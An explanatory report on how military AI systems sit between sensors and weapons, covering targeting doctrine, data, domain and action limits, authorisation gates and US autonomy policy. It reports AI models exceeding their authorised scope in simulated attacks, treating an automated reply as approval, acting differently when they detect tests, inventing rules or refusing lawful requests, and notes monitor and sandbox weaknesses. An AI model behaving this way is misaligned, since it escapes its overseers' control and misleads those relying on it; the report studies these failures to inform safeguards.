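# What a military AI system may see and act on: operating limits, national control, and the line between advice and autonomous action

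## How software is placed between a sensor and a weapon

Armed forces place software between the sensors that detect objects and the weapons that strike them. Some of this software draws boxes around vehicles in drone video, some ranks possible targets for a commander, and some fires a weapon when certain conditions are met. The practice long predates the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The first decision-support systems, which analyse data or rank options but leave the decision to act to a person, also date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how the early ones ran on complex decision trees.

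The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when machine learning in weapons was still experimental, to bring AI to its forces. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, is now the best-documented example of software placed between sensors and weapons. It is built mainly by Palantir, a data-integration company. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that it is now used by every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what they could have managed before. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) found that in army exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people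 using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. These figures measure speed and headcount, not error rates.

### From detection to engagement

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US forces' joint doctrine manual on targeting, divides an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain. "Fix" includes identifying the object, and "target" covers both choosing what to attack and getting permission, so it is clearer to count seven steps. CSIS and Probasco describe Maven being used in all seven.

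| Step | What has to happen | What the software already does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone notices an object that may matter | Recognition models scan satellite and drone feeds and mark objects on the screen |
| Identify | Staff establish what the object is and where | Models propose a label, which analysts confirm or reject |
| Track | Sensors keep following it | The platform combines many feeds on one map |
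| Select | Staff choose a target and a means of attack | An algorithm ranks the available weapons; users compare time to strike, distance and fuel |
| Authorise | A person with the authority approves | Software carries the request up the chain of command |
| Engage | The order reaches a unit, which attacks | A user sends the strike order from the same screen |
| Assess | Staff judge the effect and whether to attack again | Sensor feeds show the result, and the platform stores damage assessments |

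Suppose a coastal radar detects an unknown aircraft approaching a port at low altitude, forty kilometres away. The aircraft does not reply to the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. *JP 3-60* mostly concerns attacks on an enemy's forces and installations, but air defenders face the same questions in roughly the same order. They may have only minutes or seconds to answer them.

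In the manual's terms, the radar return is at first an emerging target, meaning a detection worth a closer look. If staff cannot tell what it is, they keep it in the find step and continue looking. "Unknown" is a separate category, and a detection does not become "hostile" just because it stays unknown. Staff then have to identify the aircraft from observed characteristics: what a camera shows, what the aircraft's own radar emits, and whether its transponder answers the query. The missing reply is some evidence, but a broken transponder would also fail to reply. If the radar loses the aircraft behind a headland, staff probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again, because the next return in that area could come from a different aircraft.

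Selection begins with what the manual calls validation, in which staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (a state's orders on when and against whom its forces may use force). They estimate the damage to people and property nearby, match a weapon to the target and ask for approval. After approval, the engaging unit must still receive and understand the order, and characterising the aircraft continues throughout the engagement. If the aircraft's pilot makes radio contact at the last moment, that is a reason to stop.

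Approval comes from command authority, the power a state gives particular officers to order the use of force. Software does not hold this authority. A commander can delegate it or use it in advance. For urgent targets, *JP 3-60* recommends settling as much as possible beforehand and giving the power to engage to the command post with the best information and direct communications to the crews. It also notes that when one platform carries both the sensor and the weapon, the first steps can nearly merge and approval can become much shorter. A system may therefore involve very little human activity at the moment of firing but still rely on substantial human decision-making, done hours or weeks earlier by people who had never seen the target.

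### What the law asks of the people who decide

Three duties in the law of armed conflict come up whenever software is placed between a sensor and a weapon. An Outlook India explainer on autonomous weapons describes all three. Distinction means telling military objectives from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to protect civilians.

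For the aircraft, distinction depends on whether it is a bomber or a charter flight with an electrical fault. Proportionality means weighing the harm from wreckage that may land on the port against what the attacker expects to gain by shooting. Precaution might mean calling the aircraft on the civilian emergency frequency or sending a fighter to look, if there is time.

Software can help with parts of the decision to strike, such as the collateral damage estimate, which is partly a calculation. *JP 3-60* treats that estimate as something that informs the commander's judgement of proportionality. There is no formula for the judgement. A lawful strike may also be unwise. In British practice, as War on the Rocks describes it, a legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should.

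### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

People use "AI" for kinds of software that work and fail in different ways. Wood and colleagues argue that military debates should avoid the term as far as possible and name the system in question. For the chain from sensor to weapon, the useful division is between fixed rules, trained recognition models, and large language models together with the agents built on them.

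A fixed-rule system applies conditions that its programmers wrote down. For example, it may treat an object as a threat if the object is heading towards the ship, above a certain speed and within a certain distance. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which wants limits on such weapons, explains that many long-standing defensive weapons use fixed "target profiles" of this sort, often from a fixed position with the operator close by. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) gives the short-range Phalanx gun and the long-range Patriot missile system as its air-defence examples. Engineers can read the rules and work out what the system will do with a given input, but the system can fail in a situation that nobody wrote a rule for. An airliner with a dead transponder, descending fast towards an airfield beside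 the port, may meet every condition that the programmers meant for an attacking jet.

Developers train a recognition model on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A training program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the labels well enough. In practice, an AI model is its weights plus the code that passes an input through them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Someone who can replace the weights can also change its behaviour while the operator's screen looks the same.

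Given a camera image of the aircraft, such a model returns a label and usually a score. Its output becomes less reliable when conditions in the field differ from the training examples. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Maven exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that its developers had to improve it for other conditions. A model that has learned twelve types of aircraft may well assign one of the twelve to a thirteenth, sometimes with a high score. The size of a training set is weak evidence that a model will handle unfamiliar cases. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals less than ten hours of film, and ask whether it is enough for a weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary more than film does, and they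 concede that the developers probably chose with care. But neither figure measures how the missile performs when it encounters a vehicle, season or camouflage net that the frames left out.

Large language models are also trained, but on far broader material, including web pages, books and code, and they produce text such as summaries, answers and plans. An agent is a program that lets a language model plan a series of steps and call tools, for example to search a database, run a calculation or draft an order. In Maven, CSIS reports, language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections from the recognition models. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, launched a project with agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within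 seconds (*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*).

A language model can state something false in fluent prose, and an agent can then act on it. The model might present two reports on the aircraft as independent confirmation when both came from the same radar track. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested how language models handle legal questions based on military doctrine. The models did fairly well at picking facts out of a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, but worse at weighing proportionality under uncertainty. Some invented rules to justify an action. Others refused lawful requests, which is also a failure if a commander is relying on the answer.

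*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 scenarios and found that none fully followed the law. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. How readily a model refused military requests did not predict how lawfully it behaved when it complied. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although those scenarios were as violent as the ones set elsewhere.

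The percentages do not carry over to Maven or similar systems, because they come from general-purpose models answering test scenarios, and a fielded system has its own data, instructions and checks. Models also change quickly. Invented facts have become less common, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), but some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes any test score harder to trust. The finding most likely to last is that these models are better at picking out the facts than at making the judgement that has to follow.

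A language model is usually too large to fit inside a missile or a drone, so other software reaches it through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to send a request to another and get an answer back. The model may run on the supplier's computers or on the military's own. For secret work it has to run on a classified network, which armed forces keep separate from the public internet and open only to cleared users. In May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies would deploy AI on two levels of such networks, Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 handles secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Moving a model onto these networks is slow. Until 2026 Maven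 had relied on language models from one company, Anthropic, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that he could not simply turn on a few others.

### One output, three connections

Suppose a recognition model processes the radar track and a camera image of the aircraft near the port and returns one line, "attack aircraft, 0.87."

If the model's line of output goes only to a map display, it is information. An operator sees a labelled symbol, can compare it with the flight schedule, and may decide that the model is wrong. If the same line goes into decision-support software, it becomes a recommendation. The software moves the aircraft to the top of a list, proposes a missile battery that can reach it in time, and drafts a request for the commander's approval. If the line goes to the launcher, with a rule to engage any aircraft labelled hostile with a score above 0.85 and inside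 thirty kilometres, it becomes a trigger. The battery is then an autonomous weapon system under US policy, because once activated it can select and engage a target without further intervention by an operator.

The weights and the chance of a wrong label are the same in all three arrangements. Wood and colleagues likewise point out that software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets may make exactly the same mistakes, but the two differ in how much depends on their output.

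When a drone carries its own targeting software, the human operator may choose the exact target or only the location to attack. Outlook India reported an example of each from 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that complete an attack by themselves after an operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the order to engage. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation concluded that operators had directed the drone to the station and that its software had then picked the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. Russia has not publicly confirmed this, and the finding relies on recovered wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists.

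Official descriptions do not always make clear where a system sits between sensor and weapon. The announcement of Agent Network states that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The AI strategy that set up the project (Department of War, 2026) describes its scope as battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". These descriptions are consistent if "execution" means passing on an order that a commander has already given, but they conflict if an agent's output can release a weapon. The announcement does not describe the connections that would show which is the case.

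A configuration change can allow software that only displayed information to trigger actions, without any change to the model, so inspecting the model alone will miss it. Who can make that change matters as much as the current setting. NATO has its own version of Maven, and an official told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that the alliance owns the data, runs the system on its own servers and controls every update. The official called this "full sovereignty", although deciding when to install an update is different from being able to write one. Assessing any software between a sensor and a weapon therefore means establishing what limits apply to the data it uses, the conditions it runs in and the actions it can set off, and who can change those limits.

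## The limits on what a system may see and act on

The explicit limits on a military AI system are its domain parameters, which come in three sets. Observation limits restrict which sensors, data sources and classification levels the system may use. The operational design domain defines the conditions for which its makers designed and tested the system. Action limits restrict what the system may engage, where, when, how many times and with which weapon.

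The main reason to keep these limits separate is that different people set them. Security officers and data owners decide what a system may see. Engineers and testers find out where it works, and no order can extend that. For example, ordering a battery to fire in fog does not help its camera see through the fog. Authority to act comes from the chain of command, and a system does not gain more of it by working well. A single list of "approved uses" does not show who set each limit or, after an accident, whether the data, the testing or the orders were at fault.

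### What a system may see

US classification levels reflect how much harm disclosure would do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a job-related reason, which officials call need-to-know. An officer with a Top Secret clearance who runs a port's air defence is not entitled to read Top Secret reports about submarine design. Some US documents also carry a marking that bars all foreigners, and others list the countries that may see them. As a result, officers from different countries in the same allied headquarters may see different maps even if their clearances are equal.

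Software needs these rules in a form that a computer can apply. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the non-profit research company MITRE, wrote the best-known version for the US Air Force. Their model gives each program and each file a label made up of a level and a set of categories, such as a project or a group of countries. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Two rules follow:

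- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

An access list, which can shut out particular users whose labels would pass, completes the model.

The ban on writing down exists because a program that has read secrets could copy them, through malice or a fault, to a place where people without clearance can read them. The ban causes trouble as soon as an AI system has to act. If a model reads a Secret intelligence feed and sends aiming data to a gun on an unclassified network, the rule blocks the message as a write down, even though it contains only a bearing and a range. The usual workaround is a small trusted program, called a guard, that inspects each message and passes only those in fixed formats. Some information still leaks, because an enemy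 who watches which drones the gun shoots at can learn what the feed detects.

Agents built on language models make labels harder to maintain. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent retrieves inputs from sources nobody fixed at design time and may keep what it found in memory. A Secret fact it read on Monday can then appear in an answer on Tuesday. On a strict reading of Bell and LaPadula, the agent's label has to rise to cover everything it has read and stay there until someone wipes the memory. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a conceptual design for Brazil's navy, army and air force, discusses data access, sensor access and permissions together, for settings from administration to tactics.

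Labels also fail to protect secrets that can be worked out by combining permitted sources. A clerk at a naval port may be allowed to read the tide tables, crane bookings, fuel deliveries and leave roster. Together, these may show which night a warship sails, which the clerk is not allowed to know. Each read obeys the rules, and the combined answer gets the highest label among its inputs, which is still too low. Something similar happened in 2018, when researchers noticed that the fitness company Strava's public map of its users' exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases, although one soldier's run revealed very little.

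US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that merits classification, but an official has to notice this first. Assembling the items used to take a person days, so few people did it. Software that can search every permitted source does it whenever a question calls for it, even if the user didn't intend that. An observation limit for such software therefore has to cover combinations and outputs as well as individual sources. This is hard to automate because the program that checks the output needs criteria for what would be revealing.

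These rules protect secrets, but they don't protect the system from false data. The ban on reading up still lets a system read an unclassified camera feed that an enemy has tampered with. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this in 1977 by reversing the two rules, so that a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself. A weapon needs both a maximum secrecy level and a minimum trust level for the data it reads. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) partly meets the second need by calling for data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

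### The conditions that testing covered

The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, including weather, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features. A carmaker might declare that its system is designed for dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 kilometres an hour. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that the international standard ISO 34503 gives manufacturers a common format for such declarations at Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation. A Level 5 car needs no declaration because its domain is unlimited. The military equivalent would be a weapon that works in any conditions against any enemy, and it is hard to imagine a test that could support that claim.

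A system may still work outside its domain, but there is no longer the same reason to expect it to. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which proposes a safety design for language-model agents, treats all later guarantees as void outside the certified domain, even if the machine can physically operate there. A monitor estimates the state of the world from sensor data, blocks any part of a plan that falls outside the domain, and starts a fallback if the machine leaves it. The paper gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but is forbidden to do so at certain hours by hospital policy. It counts that policy as part of the domain. For weapons, it is better to treat such a ban as an action limit, because a commander can quickly lift a ban but cannot extend a camera's range by order.

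General-purpose models have no natural domain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that this makes their risks impossible to assess, because they have too many possible uses. She proposes declaring a domain for each intended use, covering the application, the people involved and the routes by which data enter. By that reasoning, a language model that did well at office work has no tested domain for targeting until someone declares one and tests the model in it. The declaration should also cover what the human operators can do, as the "operational envelope" for ships does in the teleoperation paper. Trials of a battery with a crew of three do not show that it would pass with one tired operator.

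Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked how the idea would apply to command and control, the work of directing forces. They suggest that testers declare a limited role for an agent, such as advising or planning, sample scenarios from within that role, and make no claims beyond it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds that the samples must match how often each condition occurs, which is the responsibility of whoever checks the limits.

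The approach used for driving fits military operations poorly in two respects, which Richard and colleagues acknowledge. First, roads, weather and speeds are fairly easy to list in advance, but the conditions of military operations are not. Second, an enemy can look for gaps in testing and exploit them. An enemy who learns that nobody tested a battery against slow wooden drones in heavy rain has a good reason to attack that way. The declared domain is therefore worth stealing and probably needs its own security classification. An agent's boundary can also shift without enemy action, because the agent may gain new tools or subordinate agents after certification.

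The most detailed adaptation among the 2026 papers, *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), is for software that defends computer networks. It describes a domain with four dimensions: the assets the software may touch, the time windows, the sensitivity of the data, and the responses it may use. Each dimension has lists of authorised and forbidden values. In the paper's example, the software may isolate a test machine on its own but needs two human approvals to isolate a service that customers use. If information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, the software switches to an advisory mode, in which it proposes actions and a person decides.

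For example, in one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, the software detects a server renaming files in bulk, which looks like ransomware, and cuts the server off. The renaming was an approved migration that nobody had entered in the declared domain. Kang and colleagues reasoned through such scenarios but did not measure a working system, so their paper supports the design of the table but not any failure rate.

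The analogy with cars is weakest for the fallback. A car in trouble can pull over, but a battery that stops firing while a drone heads for the fuel tanks has not reached a safe state, so its designers have to plan for what happens next.

### What a system may do

A soldier aiming a rifle knows who or what the target is, but an autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a general target profile. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, the weapon's user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or exactly when and where force will be applied. The ICRC's proposed limits all start from the user's lack of knowledge and choice.

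The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. For all others, it recommends limits on the type of target, on duration, area and scale, and on the situations of use, together with human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. The stated reason for limiting duration, area and scale is to let a person exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. The ICRC (2026) makes the same demands and wants them in a new international instrument.

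On target type, the ICRC suggests restricting these weapons to objects that are military objectives "by nature". A tank is one by nature, while a lorry becomes one by use, such as when it carries shells. This distinction matters for drone defence because a hobby quadcopter carrying a grenade is a military objective by use, but looks like a civilian quadcopter on radar. Under a strict reading, a battery could fire automatically at purpose-built attack drones, but a person would have to decide whether to fire at any quadcopter. That would put defenders at a real disadvantage, but it is roughly the right place for human control, since quadcopters are the targets a machine is least able to identify by appearance.

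If civilian traffic is spread evenly, the number of civilian objects a weapon encounters grows with the area it covers multiplied by the hours it operates, so doubling both creates four times as many opportunities for a wrong engagement. The ICRC would go further and allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would rule out a working port during the day, but might allow use there at night if the police clear the quays.

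A limit on the number of engagements restricts how many times a system can repeat a mistake. Software errors tend to recur, so a model that misidentifies one weather balloon as a drone will probably misidentify the next nine. With a cap of four, a person has to check before the fifth shot. However, a raid of ten drones uses up the allowance quickly, and the attacker may know this.

Air defenders also work under a weapon status, an order that sets when they may fire. Under "weapons free" they may engage anything they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" restricts them to targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" to self-defence or a direct order. A change from "weapons free" to either of the others forbids them to engage an unidentified object unless it attacks or they are ordered to fire, so software has to receive status changes as reliably as the crew does.

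Abort conditions are the circumstances in which a weapon must stop an engagement it has begun. The DoD directive requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing. The value of this requirement depends on the weapon, because an operator may be able to divert a missile in flight but cannot call back a shell that arrives two seconds after firing. The directive also requires senior officials to conduct another review of a new version if it falls outside what they approved and differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

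Whether limits set in advance count as human control is disputed. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* recounts a 2020 scheme by the ICRC and SIPRI that begins with limits on the weapon itself, such as target type, but it insists that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. US targeting doctrine, by contrast, recommends deciding as much as possible beforehand. The two positions differ less than they seem to when a weapon covers a small sector for one night, because the officer who sets the limits can foresee nearly everything that might fly into it. Nobody can foresee that much when a weapon searches a province for a week.

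Commanders already write many of these limits as rules of engagement, but they write them for people. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets out ten such rules to constrain a language model that helps run a checkpoint. One forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Sensors measure speed, heading and heat, so somebody has to decide which readings count as evidence of hostile intent. Another rule, which is easier to carry out, makes defensive monitoring the default when intent is ambiguous.

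### The three sets as one rule

For any action that a system might take, three questions need an answer.

- *D*: does the action rest only on data that the system may use?
- *C*: do the present conditions lie inside the domain that testers covered?
- *A*: does the action lie inside the authority that the commander gave?

The system may act only if *D*, *C* and *A* are all true. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter condition for business software that works in several steps. A run complies only if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the declared domain and satisfies all the rules, so one bad step makes the run non-compliant even if the final result looks fine.

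Each answer can be "yes", "no" or "unknown". A single "no" forbids the action. If no answer is "no" but at least one is "unknown", the system holds and asks a person. Programmers can easily get this wrong, because many programs treat a missing value as zero, or an empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The limits also have to cover combinations. Kang and colleagues define their domain as a set of permitted combinations rather than four separate lists. Suppose a port allows its gun only at night and its radio jammer only by day. Separate lists of permitted equipment and times would also allow the gun by day, when dockers are working beneath it. The framework can permit exceptions, such as a normally forbidden response during a severe attack, if the system can observe the conditions for the exception. Commanders will want such exceptions for mass raids, and it is much safer to write them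 down beforehand.

If an action breaks only the area limit, only the area check can stop it, so having three checks does not make the rule three times as safe. If each check misses one violation in a hundred, then one in a hundred actions that break only the area limit will get through, however good the other two checks are.

### A counter-drone battery at a port

Suppose a port has a battery with a radar, a radio receiver, two cameras, a gun and a jammer. Its commander permits automatic fire within the limits below. The numbers are invented.

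| Set | Limit | Automatic fire permitted | Automatic fire forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sensors | The battery's own radar, receiver and cameras | Street cameras, phone-location data |
| Observation | Data feeds | Air tracks up to Secret that the crew's country may see; the harbour's flight schedule, which counts as missing after five minutes | Anything above Secret; tracks that allies have not released |
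| Conditions | Visibility | More than 3 km | 3 km or less |
| Conditions | Wind | Below 15 metres a second | 15 metres a second or more |
| Conditions | Objects in view | Up to six | Seven or more |
| Action | Target type | Four models of fixed-wing attack drone | Crewed aircraft, quadcopters, boats, people |
| Action | Area | Seaward sector, 0.5 to 3 km from the gun | The town and the ferry lane |
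| Action | Time window | 22:00 to 04:00, with the quays clear of civilians | Any other time |
| Action | Engagements | Four, until a person renews the allowance | A fifth |
| Action | Weapon and status | Gun, under "weapons tight" | Jammer; fire at unidentified objects |
| Action | Abort | No abort signal present | Operator's stop; lost track; friendly or civil transponder reply; boat under the line of fire |

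At 01:20 the radar picks up an object 2.2 kilometres out to sea, approaching at 45 metres a second. Both cameras match it to one of the four drone models. The flight schedule, updated two minutes ago, lists no flights. The night is clear and calm, the quays are empty, and the gun has not yet fired. All three answers are yes, so the gun may fire. The operator has at most 38 seconds to object before the drone is too close for the gun, and less if the gun fires sooner.

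At 02:05 a second drone of the same model approaches over the town. The cameras have an even better view, and the recognition model returns a score of 0.99. The data are permitted and the conditions are inside the domain, but the drone is outside the permitted sector, so the gun does not fire. Even a perfect score would not change this, because the score measures how well the object matches a drone, not whether fragments would land on houses. The drone may still hit the port. The commander accepted that risk when drawing the sector, and the operator, who now has an alarm and a track, can call on another weapon or ask for wider authority.

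Sea fog has arrived by 03:10. An object appears 2.6 kilometres out, moving at 22 metres a second. The sensor puts visibility between 2.5 and 3.5 kilometres, so it may be above or below the limit. The camera label switches between an attack drone and the survey drone that the harbour authority sometimes flies. The flight schedule was last updated forty minutes ago. None of the checks gives a clear "no", but data, conditions and target type are all unknown. The battery holds fire, sounds the alarm and keeps tracking the object. The operator has about 95 seconds to telephone the harbour office before the object passes inside the gun's minimum range.

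A badly written program would have read the stale schedule as "no flights tonight", the same mistake as in the ransomware scenario. If the harbour office does not answer the telephone, the rule bars the machine from deciding but does not cover what the operator should do.

### An instruction, a trained habit or a gate

There are three ways to implement these limits. Engineers can write them into the instructions that a language model receives. The developer can train the model so that it tends to keep to such limits. Or engineers can build an authorisation gate, which is separate software or a procedure that blocks an action unless set conditions are met.

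Instructions are easy to write, and staff can change them in minutes, but they are only text and the model may act against them. The best recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which tested GPT-6 Astra, a language model from the US company OpenAI, in simulated security exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra acted outside its authorised scope more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

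For anyone who writes limits, a more useful result than the headline rate came when AISI tightened the instructions to name the listed, local parts of the environment as the only ones in scope. Astra still occasionally went outside them. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and in some runs it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a chain of command, approval has to come from an identified person with the power to give it, so a message in the conversation is not enough.

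These were simulations of computer security work with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, and AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often a targeting agent would leave its sector, but they show that a capable model can cross a clear boundary it has been given.

OpenAI had the same problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, also links the decision to the behaviour that AISI found. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts,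 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That result measures the model's skill and does not show whether it stays within its scope.

Unlike an instruction, training changes the model's weights, so it applies whatever the user types. But it only makes some behaviors more or less likely and can't guarantee any of them. OpenAI states that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, while AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both can be correct, because a model can improve on average but get worse under one kind of pressure, and a military buyer would care most about the pressure of its own missions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Training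 can also make models too restrictive, and *ARMOR 2025* found that some refused lawful military requests.

A gate works whether or not the model cooperates. Richard and colleagues describe one approach in which engineers write precise rules, such as which classes of action need prior authorisation, and a checker applies them when the model's output becomes a command to another program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes doing this for rules of engagement. Before each manoeuvre, a chip in the drone would check clauses that were loaded before launch. For some classes of engagement, several designated officers would each have a separate check, and force would require an "allow" from every one, so that one compromised component could not authorise it. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

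The requirements for a good gate date from 1972, when James Anderson, in a study for the US Air Force, described the mechanism that should enforce rules on access to data. It must check every request, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. A second language model that judges the first is far too large to meet the last requirement. Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

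At the port, the gate could be a few hundred lines of ordinary code that compares the time, bearing, range and number of shots with the table, though whoever owns the gate can change the table. Observation limits suit a gate even better, because a system cannot misuse a feed that nobody connected. The target type is harder to check. If the gate takes the label from the same recognition model that generated the request to fire, it adds nothing on that point, so it needs independent evidence, such as a second sensor or the flight schedule. The gate also has to sit on the only route to the launcher. A recognition model will not look for another route, but an agent with access to other tools might find one. AISI warns that sandboxes, the sealed environments that confine such models, could become less reliable as the models get better at escaping them.

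Some limits cannot be coded as gates. Software can check that the radar shows no boat under the line of fire, but a person has to decide whether protecting a half-empty fuel depot justifies the risk to a family asleep on a yacht at the edge of the sector. The commander has to make that decision when drawing the sector, or the operator has to make it in the 95 seconds after the alarm.

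## Where advice ends and autonomous action begins

The port battery may fire at four models of attack drone. Its commander chose the models, the sector and the hours, but nobody chose the drone that came in from the sea at 01:20. Under DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, that makes the battery an autonomous weapon system. The operator had 38 seconds to object, but a battery with that safeguard still belongs to a subgroup of autonomous weapon systems.

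### The categories in US policy

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let the operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon has failed. The directive therefore classes supervised systems as fully autonomous, although people often place them midway between semi-autonomous and autonomous systems.

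The glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "select" and does not include finding candidates. As long as the operator decides which targets or groups to attack, a semi-autonomous weapon may therefore automatically search for possible targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself in the last seconds.

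The glossary does not define "engage". Its closest entry, "unintended engagement", means using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, so to engage is to use force. The directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so the force need not kill or strike anything. The port's jammer would probably fall under the directive if it chose its own targets. The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or mines, among other things.

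A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and not a model of tank or aircraft. An operator who picks out the six tanks crossing a certain bridge has selected a group, but if the operator orders an attack on any tank of the same model in the valley, the weapon selects the targets. The port commander's list of four drone models also describes types of target, not a specific group.

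None of these definitions mentions AI. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen pointed out that traditional software is enough to make a weapon autonomous. Israel's Harpy, a decades-old drone, can circle an area for up to nine hours, compare radar signals with a stored library of enemy radars and dive on a match.

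Under the directive, the category of a homing missile that locks on to a target after launch depends on how crews use it as well as how engineers built it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into a busy strait without such precautions, the seeker would choose which ship to hit.

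### No rule that a person must approve each shot

Many people, including senior US officers, have believed that Pentagon policy requires a human in the loop, a person who approves each engagement. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said a similar limit on lethal force against people was well within current policy.

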